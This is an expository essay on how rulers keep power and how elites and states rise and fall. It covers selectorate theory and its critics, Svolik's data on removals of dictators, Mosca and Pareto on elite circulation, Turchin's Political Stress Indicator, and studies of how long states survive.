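Selectorate theory is the best-known theory of how rulers keep the support of the people who enforce their rule. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, it included every adult, since all could vote, but Hussein needed the support of only the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

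Rulers can reward their supporters with private goods, such as contracts or protection from prosecution, which go only to those supporters. They can also provide public goods, such as courts and clean water, which benefit everyone. Suppose a country of 20,000 adults has a budget of 1,000,000 coins. Spending it on public goods would give each adult a benefit worth 150 coins, or 3,000,000 in all. A ruler with 10 essential supporters could instead give each of them 100,000 coins, which they would much prefer. If he needs 10,000 supporters, an equal share is only 100 coins, so they would rather have the public goods. Public goods become the better offer once he needs more than about 6,700 supporters, even if he doesn't care about anyone's welfare.

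A larger selectorate makes a ruler's supporters more loyal, because someone who helps a challenger take power is less likely to keep his place afterwards. The new ruler needs only W supporters and can choose them from all S members of the selectorate. If he chooses at random, each member's chance of being chosen is W/S.

| System | W | S | Equal share of the budget | Chance of a place under a new ruler | Expected reward for deserting |
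|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged elections | 10 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0.05% | 50 |
| Military junta | 10 | 20 | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 |
| Democracy | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The ruler who rigs elections can keep each supporter for little more than 50 coins and pocket nearly the whole budget. The head of the junta has to pay out more than half the budget. In the democracy, a supporter who switches sides risks little, because he enjoys the public goods whoever wins. In the full theory, a challenger can also offer supporters a large payment to switch sides. This raises the amount the incumbent must pay to keep them, but the risk that the challenger will later exclude them still favours the incumbent.

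A dictator has a reason to hold elections he does not intend to lose, because they make almost anyone a possible replacement for a disloyal supporter. His supporters would prefer a junta or a democracy, where they are harder to threaten with replacement. Rulers who recruited slaves and foreigners as officials wanted similar power over them.

The supporters who matter most to a ruler are often the hardest to replace. A general whose troops are loyal to him personally has little to fear from 20,000 voters with no command experience, because they couldn't do his job. The ruler's protection against him depends on how many people could, and there may be only two or three.

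### Measuring the coalition

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed the theory in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. They reported that countries with larger coalitions had faster growth, better health and higher literacy, and that leaders lasted longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate. They could not count coalitions directly, so they estimated their size from general features of each political system. In their 2001 article, they acknowledged that such estimates can miss a lot. India scored only 0.75 out of 1 for coalition size, and even that may have been too high, because local patrons in many constituencies could deliver whole blocs of votes.

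*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) reports a serious statistical error in the book *The Logic of Political Survival*. Large coalitions and democracy usually go together, so a fair test has to separate their effects. The book's tests removed from each country's democracy score everything that coalition and selectorate size could predict, then controlled only for what was left. This attributed the overlap entirely to the coalition, as leaving democracy out would have done. When Clarke and Stone used the actual scores, 33 of the 70 published results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The book had linked the largest coalitions to almost 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too large.

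They also noted that W and W/S were correlated at 0.99 in the data. The tests therefore could not distinguish between the theory's two mechanisms: large coalitions make private rewards too expensive, and a low W/S makes supporters afraid to leave.

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors accepted that the book's tests were wrong and published new ones that they said supported the theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, then built an index that generally predicted 30 measures of government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type. The new index is an improvement, but it still measures coalition size indirectly. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises the more basic problem that the selectorate may have no clear meaning in a country whose formal rules have little to do with who takes power.

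Some countries also fit the theory badly. China and Vietnam have combined narrow political control with fast growth and large reductions in poverty. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, attribute the poor fit to two assumptions. The theory treats schools and free speech as parts of the same package of public goods, so it doesn't allow for a ruler who provides one while suppressing the other. It also assumes that all supporters want the same things. A coalition of ten factory owners may want ports and literate workers, while ten owners of diamond mines may want neither, so a ruler's policies depend on who his supporters are as well as how many he has.

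For *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 country experts which social groups had kept some 2,000 regimes in power between 1789 and 2020, and how large those groups were. On average, dominant-party autocracies had larger supporting coalitions than military ones, as researchers had assumed. But in more than a tenth of the observations of military regimes, the coalition was larger than that of the typical dominant-party regime. Egypt under Nasser had a broad coalition, for example, while Bolivia's military rulers in the 1820s and 1830s had a very narrow one. Regime type is therefore a poor guide to coalition size. Autocracies also broadened their support during much of the twentieth century, without holding elections they could lose.

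*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) uses these data and reports that broad coalitions help regimes last. For an otherwise average regime, the yearly risk of breakdown falls from about 10% with one supporting group to less than 4% with ten or more. This does not contradict selectorate theory, which is about the survival of leaders rather than systems of rule. A democracy can last for two centuries while replacing its leader every few years. Larger coalitions also made popular uprisings less likely to end a regime, but did not clearly reduce the risk from military coups.

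### How dictators fall

The difference between uprisings and coups is central to the political scientist Milan Svolik's work. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), he argues that every dictator has to control the masses and also share power with the allies who help him do so. Svolik examined all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or an official procedure, such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish what had happened to 303 of them.

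| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders were still the most common threat when Svolik left out leaders who had lasted less than a year. He counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is one example.

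Public opposition may still matter to dictators, because the figures record only who removed the leader. Insiders may act because they see a crowd protesting, and heavy spending on police may prevent uprisings that would otherwise have happened. Even so, the commander of those police is one of the people a dictator should worry about most.

Allies are dangerous to a ruler partly because nobody can enforce their bargain with him. If he takes more than they agreed, they can only threaten to overthrow him, and that threat does little to stop him from reducing their share gradually. Suppose the allies receive 60 bags of silver a year, and a rebellion has an 80% chance of protecting this income but would leave them with nothing if it failed. Rebelling is worth 48 bags on average, so they put up with a ruler who cuts their share to 50. He spends the difference on bodyguards, which lowers their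 chance of success to 60% and the value of rebelling to 36, so they now accept 38 bags. More bodyguards lower the chance to 40% and the value to 24, and they accept 26. If he had cut their share from 60 to 26 at the start, they would have rebelled.

Far-sighted allies would resist a ruler's first cut to their power only if they could see what he was planning and trusted each other to act in time. Svolik uses this kind of reasoning to explain how a few leaders move from contested autocracy, in which allies can still threaten the ruler, to established autocracy, in which they cannot. Most attempts should fail, because the ruler has to succeed several times in a row and allies often rebel.

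Joseph Stalin began as one of several Soviet leaders in the 1920s and defeated his rivals a few at a time, often with the help of men he later destroyed. Khrushchev reported in 1956 that Stalin's government had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee chosen in 1934. Mao Zedong listened to other interests in the Chinese leadership before 1958 and overrode them later. Once rulers have this much power over their allies, the allies rarely remove them. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule.

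Regular meetings and clear rules can help allies notice a leader's power grab early, but they still have to be able to stop him. Svolik's examples of such institutions include the standing committee that leads China's Communist Party, and in 2012 he could describe leadership changes there as regular and institutionalised. But China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022.

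### Privileges that keep the peace

In Svolik's account, allies share power with a dictator who is already in place. North, Wallis and Weingast (2009), in *Violence and Social Orders*, instead begin with several armed men and ask why any of them would stop fighting. They object that accounts such as Olson's treat the state as a single bandit and leave out how he gets other violent people to cooperate.

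Two warlords might each earn 10 bags of silver a year while they fight. Neither can safely disarm first. If they divide the land and each recognises the other's right to tax his half, each earns 16 a year in peace. The extra 6 is a rent, meaning income above what they could get from their best alternative. A surprise attack might bring one of them a one-time gain of 15, but it would restart the war and cost him 6 a year, so he would be worse off after three years. Both keep their weapons, and the peace holds because each knows the other would also lose from war.

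Ruling coalitions include priests, traders and judges as well as soldiers, and each member has a privilege that depends on the coalition's survival. These privileges have to be exclusive. If anyone could open a trading company, competition would reduce profits, and the traders in the coalition would have less reason to protect the regime. North and colleagues call this arrangement a limited access order, or natural state, and estimated in 2009 that about 85% of the world's people lived under one. The rest lived in what they call open access orders, where almost anyone can form a company or political party, and elected governments control the army and police.

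On this view, monopolies and corruption can help to prevent civil war, so a reformer who abolishes a general's import licence may give him a reason to use his troops. The peace is also fragile. If one of two warlords grows stronger, he will demand a larger share, and fighting may break out when they disagree about how strong he has become.

North and colleagues illustrate their framework with historical examples but have not tested it. Privileges are easy to find in almost any society, and after a war it is easy to conclude that they no longer matched the balance of force. A real test would need to measure both the privileges and the balance of force before the war. Still, the framework explains why many rulers tolerate rich and powerful subjects who seem to endanger them.

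### Believing that others will obey

No ruler can pay every soldier enough to make obedience worthwhile in every situation. Many people obey because they think the ruler has a right to command, which Weber called legitimacy. Others obey because they expect everyone else to. Outsiders find it hard to tell these beliefs apart, and a ruler who has lost legitimacy can stay in power as long as people still expect each other to obey.

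Legitimacy is hard to measure where criticism is dangerous. In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, without asking which ones. Half the respondents saw a list that also included Vladimir Putin. The difference between the two groups' average answers suggested that about 80% of people supported him, not far below the share who said so when asked openly. This is good evidence that a ruler can be truly popular without free elections, although people can approve of a president without believing that he has a right to rule.

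In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on expectations. He imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, another will join if one person is already rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. The whole crowd riots. If the person who needs one companion instead needs two, the riot ends with a single rioter, even though the crowd's opinions are almost identical to what they were before.

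In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran used this idea to explain why the fall of communism in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People had hidden their views for so long that neither the governments nor the opposition knew how many would join a protest. A small event could therefore set off a revolution whose success looked inevitable only afterwards.

Some rulers try to stop people from learning what others think. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model leaders who face a revolt and can either restrict assembly and information or win people over with more public goods. The leaders' choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Evidence from China suggests that the Chinese authorities saw organisation as the main danger. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that censors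 left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts about events that might bring crowds together, including posts that supported the government.

### Two armies in 1989

Soldiers, like protesters, take a greater risk when they disobey alone than when they disobey together. A soldier who refuses to fire may go to prison, but a ruler can't imprison a whole army. In May 1989, as demonstrators filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into the city to enforce martial law. The authorities arrested him, and other officers led his troops in. On the night of 3 June, soldiers from several armies fired on people who were blocking their way, killing hundreds and perhaps many more. The protests ended and the Communist Party stayed in power. Xu's refusal had little effect because his superiors could replace him before others joined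 him.

In Romania that December, soldiers also obeyed at first and shot demonstrators in the city of Timişoara. The dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu then called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn the unrest, which let his opponents see how many they were. The crowd turned on him. He promised higher pay, then ordered the security forces to clear the streets. The next day the defence minister died, officially by suicide, but many soldiers suspected murder. Svolik writes that as protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Ceauşescu fled by helicopter, and three days later soldiers shot him and his wife after a brief trial.

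Comparing China and Romania does not show why China's army held together and Romania's did not. China's leaders had two weeks to bring in more troops after crowds blocked their first attempt, while Romania's army changed sides within about a day. Ceauşescu had also favoured the secret police over the army, so army officers had less to lose. Ion Iliescu, who replaced him, had been a senior official in Ceauşescu's party.

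## How elites are replaced and how they survive replacement

Iliescu's rise from within the old ruling party would not have surprised two Italian theorists of elites. Gaetano Mosca argued in *Elementi di scienza politica* (1896) that every society has a small class that rules and a large one that obeys. Vilfredo Pareto, an economist turned sociologist, also thought that a minority always rules, but he was more interested in how its members change. Drochon (2017) notes in *What does 'elites' mean, and why do they always rule?* that the two men argued bitterly over who had thought of the idea first.

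Suppose ten landowning families govern a town through a council. When a councillor dies and his son takes the seat, the elite stays the same. If ten merchant families push the landowners out, the town has a new elite, but ten families still rule it. If the merchants later need an assembly of all householders to approve each tax, power is less concentrated, even though the same merchants hold every seat.

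People can also move often between top posts without a new elite arising. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the leaders of American business, government and the armed forces had merged into a single group whose members moved easily among the three.

### A hundred against a thousand

Mosca thought that minorities rule because they are organised. A hundred people who act together will defeat a thousand who do not, because they can deal with the thousand one at a time. A hundred people can also agree more easily than a thousand. A group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs of people and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500, by the count Johnson used for scalar stress. Mosca concluded that the larger a community is, the smaller its ruling minority can be as a proportion of it.

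An absolute monarch who destroyed his whole ruling class would therefore have to form a new one before anyone could carry out his orders. Mosca likewise argued that if the masses overthrew the ruling class, a new organised minority would have to emerge from among them, or society would collapse.

Mosca used Poland to show that a ruling class can form without foreign conquest. Early Polish villagers farmed as equals, but they had warlike neighbours, so their chiefs chose some men to fight full time and gave them a share of the harvest. Some villagers turned the job down because they preferred farming. Over generations, only the fighters became used to weapons, and their share grew until it took everything the farmers did not need to survive. When farmers tried to run away, the fighters tied them to the land by force. Mosca's source was the Polish poet Adam Mickiewicz, so the story is better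 as an illustration than as evidence.

Mosca's law covers less than it seems to. Boehm's foragers, for example, are an organised majority. Mosca excluded such cases by arguing that politics hardly exists in a tribe of fifty or a hundred people and so can't be studied there. His law then applies only to societies too large for everyone to act together, where it is much more plausible. It also doesn't distinguish a junta from a cabinet that can lose the next election, since both are organised minorities.

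### Why ruling classes decline

Mosca argued in *On the Ruling Class* (an extract from the 1939 English translation) that all ruling classes tend to become hereditary in practice, whatever the law says. Children of the powerful inherit money and contacts, and they grow up watching how people handle important business. Like Weber, Mosca thought open examinations still favoured wealthy families. In the late Roman Empire, public office passed from father to son by custom before any law required it.

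Mosca thought that a ruling class falls when its abilities lose their value. Fighters dominate where war is constant, but once the law reliably protects property, wealth brings power even to those who don't fight. The nobles of Venice declined when they stopped commanding galleys and trading overseas. A new industry, religion or branch of knowledge can therefore bring new people to power.

Pareto put more of the blame on the elite itself. He imagined giving everyone a mark out of ten for ability in their own field, such as law, chess or theft, and called the people with the highest marks the elite. Those who influenced government formed the governing elite. In practice, many of its members would have low marks, because powerful parents help their children regardless of ability. If one person in ten is able, an elite of 100 heirs has about 10 able members, while the 10,000 people outside it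 include about 1,000.

An elite can deal with these outsiders by recruiting them. Drochon relates that Pareto compared history to a river that usually absorbs its tributaries smoothly but sometimes floods. The floods are revolts, in which a new elite allies with the people against the old one and makes promises that it breaks once in power. *The circulation of the élites*, a commentary on Pareto republished in 2025, adds that the leaders of a revolt are partly ambitious outsiders and partly discontented members of the old elite. A ruling class that could recruit or destroy all such people would have little to fear from the masses.

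Recruitment can also endanger an elite. Pareto borrowed Machiavelli's distinction between foxes, who rule by cunning and compromise, and lions, who rely on force and tradition. An elite that keeps admitting clever people fills up with foxes, while the people most ready to fight accumulate outside it. The rulers can then outwit their opponents but may be unwilling or unable to resist an armed attack.

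Sparta is the commentary's main example of a closed elite. Its citizens admitted almost nobody from the other classes, and in 371 BCE they lost the battle of Leuctra to Thebes and never recovered. Ancient writers partly support this account. Herodotus credited Sparta with about 8,000 citizens in 480 BCE, and Aristotle wrote that the number later fell below 1,000. But Aristotle blamed the drop on land passing into few hands, which left many men unable to pay for the communal meals that citizenship required. This shortage of citizens can explain the defeat without any decline in their ability.

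Pareto's explanation of why elites fall is hard to disprove. He had no measure of an elite's quality apart from its success, so he could say that any elite that fell must have decayed. Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) quotes his description of history as a "graveyard of aristocracies". In his view, no amount of nepotism or educational privilege could save an aristocracy in the long run. He set no time limit, so a family that ruled for four hundred years would not disprove the claim.

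### More candidates than posts

In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), the sociologist Jack Goldstone offered an explanation based on numbers rather than quality. Peter Turchin later developed it into a mathematical model. Their structural-demographic theory traces revolutions and civil wars to falling popular wellbeing, state financial trouble, and elite overproduction, in which more people want elite positions than there are positions available.

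Suppose a country has 100 senior posts and people hold them for 20 years, so five fall vacant each year. At first, ten qualified people apply each year and five are disappointed. A generation later, universities and rich families produce 20 candidates a year for the same five vacancies. The number of candidates has doubled, but the number disappointed has tripled to 15. The disappointed candidates have education, money and contacts, which makes them useful leaders for anyone with a grievance.

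The theory also attributes the extra candidates to wages falling behind economic growth. Employers and owners then keep more of what workers produce, and more people become rich enough to aim for the top. The theory therefore traces both the poverty of most people and the rivalry among the rich to lagging wages.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the formula. Their Political Stress Indicator multiplies three numbers:

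- popular distress, (1/w) × U × A, where w is the typical wage divided by GDP per person, U is the share of people living in cities and A is the share aged 20 to 29;
- competition within the elite, (1/ε) × (e/s), where ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person, e is the elite's share of the population and s is the number of government jobs per person;
- the state's fiscal distress, D × (1 − T), where D is public debt divided by GDP and T is the share of people who trust the government.

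"Elite" here means everyone who shares in the income left over after wages, a much larger group than the few who hold most of the power.

The index can rise quickly. Suppose that half the population works, that w falls from 1 to 0.8, and that the elite grows from 1% of the population to 2%. The income left over after wages rises from 50% of GDP to 60%, but twice as many people now share it, so average elite income falls from 50 times GDP per person to 30 times. There are also twice as many rivals for each government job. Elite competition therefore rises by a factor of 50/30 × 2, or 3.3, and popular distress by a factor of 1.25, so the index more than quadruples even if debt and trust do not change.

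The example also shows a weakness in the measure. Turchin and Korotayev calculated the size and income of the American elite from equations driven mainly by wages, rather than counting the elite each year, so the same fall in wages raises both popular distress and elite competition. A high index is therefore weaker evidence of elite overproduction than it appears. Researchers who calculated the index for Poland questioned the mathematical form of its elite component, and the critic David Lempert doubts that anyone can measure the theory's main variables consistently enough to make forecasts.

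### A forecast for the 2010s

In February 2010 Turchin predicted in a letter to *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the next decade. Collective violence in the main western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, so he was not extending a trend.

Ten years later, he and Korotayev checked the forecast against an archive of political events, which counts peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots in which more than 100 people used force. In data through 2018, both became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010 in the United States and Britain. They also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Large protests followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and a crowd stormed the US Capitol in January 2021.

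The forecast got the direction right when many commentators expected continued calm. But it did not say how much instability would grow, and event counts in 2010 were so low that they had little room to fall. Only the United States and Britain had complete models, and the British one dates from 2017, so the rise in the other countries does not test the index. Turchin and Korotayev found similar trends in a second database, but that comparison stops in 2010, just before the surge.

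Other explanations would fit the same data. The financial crisis of 2008 left many people poorer, and social media made protests easier to organise. Turchin had also noticed that American political violence peaked about every fifty years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970. He left this cycle out of the model, but anyone extending it would have predicted trouble around 2020. The theory was mainly meant to explain revolutions and civil wars, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations in the United States outnumbered riots by five to one.

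Turchin and Korotayev rely mostly on historical evidence, listing about twenty crises that researchers have studied with the theory, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. But nearly all are cases in which a crisis did occur, and with hindsight a historian can usually find frustrated nobles and an indebted treasury in the years before one. A fair test would also need to include periods when the index was high but no crisis followed.

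Such tests are rare. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found 35 works mainly about the theory. Sixteen applied it to particular cases, usually without specifying what would count as a poor fit. Only two set out to test it, and one was Turchin and Korotayev's check of Turchin's own forecast. The other examined industrialised societies and found conditions that limit how well the theory works outside farming economies.

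### Families that lost their wealth

If elites fall as completely as Pareto's phrase "graveyard of aristocracies" suggests, their descendants should end up much like everyone else. Economists have tested this in two cases where elites lost much of their wealth.

The end of American slavery wiped out much of the white South's wealth. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson followed southern families through the census. They compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. For example, two families might each have been worth $20,000, with one losing $15,000 to emancipation and the other losing $5,000.

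Among families that had been equally rich, those with more slave wealth were much poorer in 1870. By 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of families that had lost less, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely. Land probably doesn't explain the recovery, because the families with more slave wealth had owned less of everything else. Ager and colleagues think that marriage and connections to other elite families probably helped, and found less evidence that business skills did. The census had stopped asking about wealth by 1900, so they judged the sons' position from other information, such as their occupations.

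China's Communists tried much harder to destroy an elite. They took the landlords' land around 1950, killed many of them, and discriminated against their children for decades. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), by Alberto Alesina and colleagues, uses archival records and modern census and survey data to compare people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite with people whose grandparents did not. The revolution leveled incomes and schooling for a generation, but the grandchildren of the elite now earn 16% more than others and have spent over 11% longer in school. The paper presents evidence that elite families passed on skills and values and that their kinship networks survived.

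Russia may show a similar pattern. In *Elite Circulation in Russia*, Boudoussier (2024) found in an ancestry survey that families with noble ancestors were more likely to have had members in high Soviet office. This is suggestive, but people often know little about their distant ancestors, and successful families have more reason to remember a noble one.

These studies measure how families fare economically, but an elite's descendants can recover much of their ancestors' economic standing without recovering their power. A landlord in 1940 could set rents and evict tenants, and earning 16% more than average does not give a grandchild either power. Former slaveholders' families regained their place among rich white southerners, but they could no longer own people.

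### What surnames can show

Surnames let researchers follow status over much longer periods. If one person in 1,000 has a certain noble surname but four in 1,000 doctors do, the name is four times as common among doctors as in the population as a whole. The faster that ratio falls towards one, the faster the group is losing its advantage.

The economist Gregory Clark applied this method to several countries, including Sweden, England and China, in *The Son Also Rises* (2014). He concluded that families typically pass on 70% to 80% of their advantage in each generation, whatever the political system. Ordinary comparisons of parents and children give lower figures, often between 20% and 50%. After five generations, a family that passes on 75% each time keeps 24% of its original advantage, while one that passes on 40% keeps 1%.

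Clark argued that income or schooling in any one generation is a noisy measure of a family's underlying status, which changes slowly. Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan objected in 2018 that averages for surname groups measure how slowly the gaps between groups close, which can differ greatly from how slowly individual families rise or fall. People who share a surname may also share a religion, region or caste, and face the same privileges or discrimination because of it. Kelly Vosters tested Clark's explanation on American families by combining several measures of each parent's status, and found that this raised estimated persistence only slightly. The critics' case is stronger, so Clark's figures are probably too high for a typical family, though they may be about right for some distinct groups.

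Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared Florentine tax records from 1427 and 2011. Their result became famous because the surnames of today's top earners were already near the top six centuries ago. But people whose surnames ranked at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn, on average, only about 5% more today than people whose surnames ranked at the 10th. The comparison also omits families that died out or left the city.

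### New rulers in old offices

New rulers usually have good reasons to keep the hierarchy they capture. Weber observed that a bureaucracy will work for whoever controls it, so the tax office and the police will work for the new rulers as they did for the old ones. Dismantling them would also leave the new rulers exposed to their enemies. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, examines autocracies between 1946 and 2010. Fewer than half of the leadership changes also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy.

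Thoroughly replacing an elite can concentrate power further. The Bolsheviks took the Russian nobles' land and drove many of them abroad. They also banned rival parties and brought most of the economy under the state, so there were soon no independent landowners, employers or newspapers to resist the new leadership. By the late 1930s Stalin had more power over his subjects than the last tsar ever had.

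Power can also spread while much of the old elite stays in place. This happens when officeholders come to depend on others who can refuse them, such as voters, taxpayers or an organised rival party. Iliescu and other former Communist officials dominated Romania's government in the early 1990s, but they had to compete in elections against parties they could not ban. Iliescu lost the 1996 presidential election and handed over the office.

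## How often concentrated power breaks up, and what breaks it

Ion Iliescu's defeat in 1996 changed who held the Romanian presidency but left the office intact. Sometimes the office disappears too, along with the state. Elman Service and other anthropologists of his time thought that societies usually progress from bands to tribes to chiefdoms to states. If so, centralised states should seldom give way to less centralised societies.

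### What followed the earliest polities

Heldring checked this against the Seshat databank. He took roughly the first 20 polities, or political communities, in each language family, added 70 early ones with no recorded family, and left out large empires. He then followed each one through its successors listed in Seshat. The sample has 143 initial polities and 156 successors, which he sorted into low, middle and high groups using Seshat's scale of centralisation.

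| Centralisation at the start | Successor low, or none | Successor middle | Successor high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| Middle | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| High | 38.3% | 11.7% | 50.0% |

Half of the highly centralised polities stayed that way, 12% fell to the middle group, and 38% fell to the low group or disappeared. The middle group was the least stable. Only 20% of its members stayed there, while 30% rose and 50% fell or disappeared. Regional lords who cooperate with a weak centre can probably also break away from it, so a centre that survives has good reason to bring them under control.

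Because Heldring counts disappearance as low, the table doesn't distinguish a kingdom that broke up into self-governing districts from one that left no successor. He also writes that polities in the middle group were about six times as likely to disappear as to advance, but the ratio in the table can be no higher than 50 to 30, or about 1.7. Both figures are evidence against steady progress, but the table's figure is much weaker evidence.

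A state can also disappear by being absorbed into a larger one. Seshat's *Political and Cultural Relations* includes the Kingdom of Kaffa, which lost its independence to the Ethiopian Empire in 1897, leaving its people under the emperor's rule instead of their own king's.

### Evidence that complexity tends to rise

Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021) reviewed two kinds of evidence in *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* and concluded that political complexity has increased more often than it has decreased.

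One kind of evidence comes from family trees of languages. Suppose ten island societies speak closely related languages, and nine have only village chiefs while the tenth also has a paramount chief above them. The simplest history is that their common ancestor had only village chiefs and the tenth society later added a level. If instead nine have a paramount chief and one does not, that one probably lost a level. Researchers can make such comparisons across a whole tree to estimate how often societies gained or lost levels.

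Currie, Greenhill and colleagues (2010), in *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia*, found that political complexity there and in the Pacific most likely rose and fell in small steps, though a model that also allowed larger falls fit the data almost as well. Their language tree suggests that speakers of Proto-Oceanic, the ancestor of many Pacific languages, had no authority above the local community. Archaeology supports at least this inference. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* points out that archaeologists have found only small settlements from that time.

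But a language's history can differ from that of its speakers. According to *Kava consumption and the rise of sociopolitical complexity in Oceania*, newcomers replaced the population of Vanuatu about 2,500 years ago, but the languages survived. The newcomers may have brought simpler political institutions, a change that the language tree would not show.

The other kind of evidence is a set of Seshat records covering more than 10,000 years. Over that time, the average and the most common levels of complexity both rose, and small, simple societies became rarer. Chance alone could have raised the average, because the first societies were about as simple as societies can be, so random change could only make some of them more complex. In that case, though, simple societies should have remained the most common, with only a few becoming very complex. Biologists call the pattern in the records a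 driven trend, because something seems to favour change in one direction.

Currie and colleagues suggest that war may have been the cause, which would also reconcile their conclusion with Heldring's table. Suppose one of ten independent villages conquers the other nine, and its chief appoints a headman in each. Nine polities have disappeared and only one has become more centralised, so a count of polities would class most of them as failures. But everyone in the ten villages now lives under more hierarchy than before.

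Heldring also measured control by the centre, whereas the other studies mainly measured size, levels of hierarchy and specialised roles. He left out large empires, which had risen furthest, while the language trees may miss chiefdoms that died out along with their languages. Heldring's table is therefore the better guide to what happens to a particular ruling centre, and the work of Currie and colleagues is the better guide to how much hierarchy people end up living under.

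### How long states last

In *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and that of empires larger than a million square kilometres at 155 years. He gives a range from four years for China's Later Han dynasty to more than a thousand for the Byzantine Empire. Kilian (2025) quotes the passage in *The Cost of Greatness*.

The book draws on *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), which covers more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. The dataset uses the dates historians commonly accept, although historians seldom define what they mean by the end of a state. Some of these states ended when a whole society collapsed. Others ended when a warlord founded a new dynasty, or when the form of government changed, as when Rome went from a republic to an empire. Even a real collapse can be hard to date. The Bronze Age states around the eastern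 Mediterranean fell over decades, but the dataset uses 1177 BCE.

A stricter version of the data counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years, according to CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the dataset. Measured lifespans depend heavily on the definition used. Counting each dynasty of imperial China as a separate state gives few lifespans over three centuries, while counting the emperor's office as one continuing hierarchy gives a lifespan of more than 2,100 years, with interruptions.

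Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found a similar average of 298 years among 168 empires, with a median of 210. His list treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. The lifespans fit a curve on which the chance of lasting at least t years is

e^(−t/298).

On this curve, an empire has about a 29% chance of ending within the next century, whether it is 10 years old or 500.

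Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, including Kemp, studied 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) and instead found that the risk rose steeply for about a state's first two centuries, then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing inequality and extractive institutions may gradually weaken a state. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist in the group, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers. Ciliberti gives outside shocks a larger role, and thinks a massive invasion or climate crisis is the more likely cause when a large empire collapses.

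Neither result is secure. Ciliberti found no statistically significant departure from the curve, but his test was lenient because he had fitted the curve to the same data. Kemp's dataset leaves out states whose authority depended on a ruler's charisma. Many of these states probably collapsed when their founders died, so omitting them could make young states look more durable than they were.

Even so, neither study found that states become safer as they age. This is surprising if an advantage in power tends to grow, especially since the most fragile states should fall early and leave the sturdier ones. A ruling group may strengthen its hold over rivals at home without making the state more durable.

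The largest empires may have been short-lived because their main danger came from within. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* used a computer to simulate Old World history. In the simulation, growing neighbours annexed 70% of states, and the other 30% collapsed internally through elite overproduction. All the largest empires collapsed internally, as they had few rivals big enough to conquer them. The simulation assumes that elite competition brings down farming states, so it shows how this explanation could work but does not confirm it.

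### War, revolution, collapse and plague

A state can fall without its people becoming more equal. Scheidel (2017), in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, argues that only four kinds of disaster have greatly narrowed the gap between rich and poor: wars that mobilise a whole society, revolutions that transform it, state collapse, and deadly plagues. In his view, no peaceful change has had a comparable effect.

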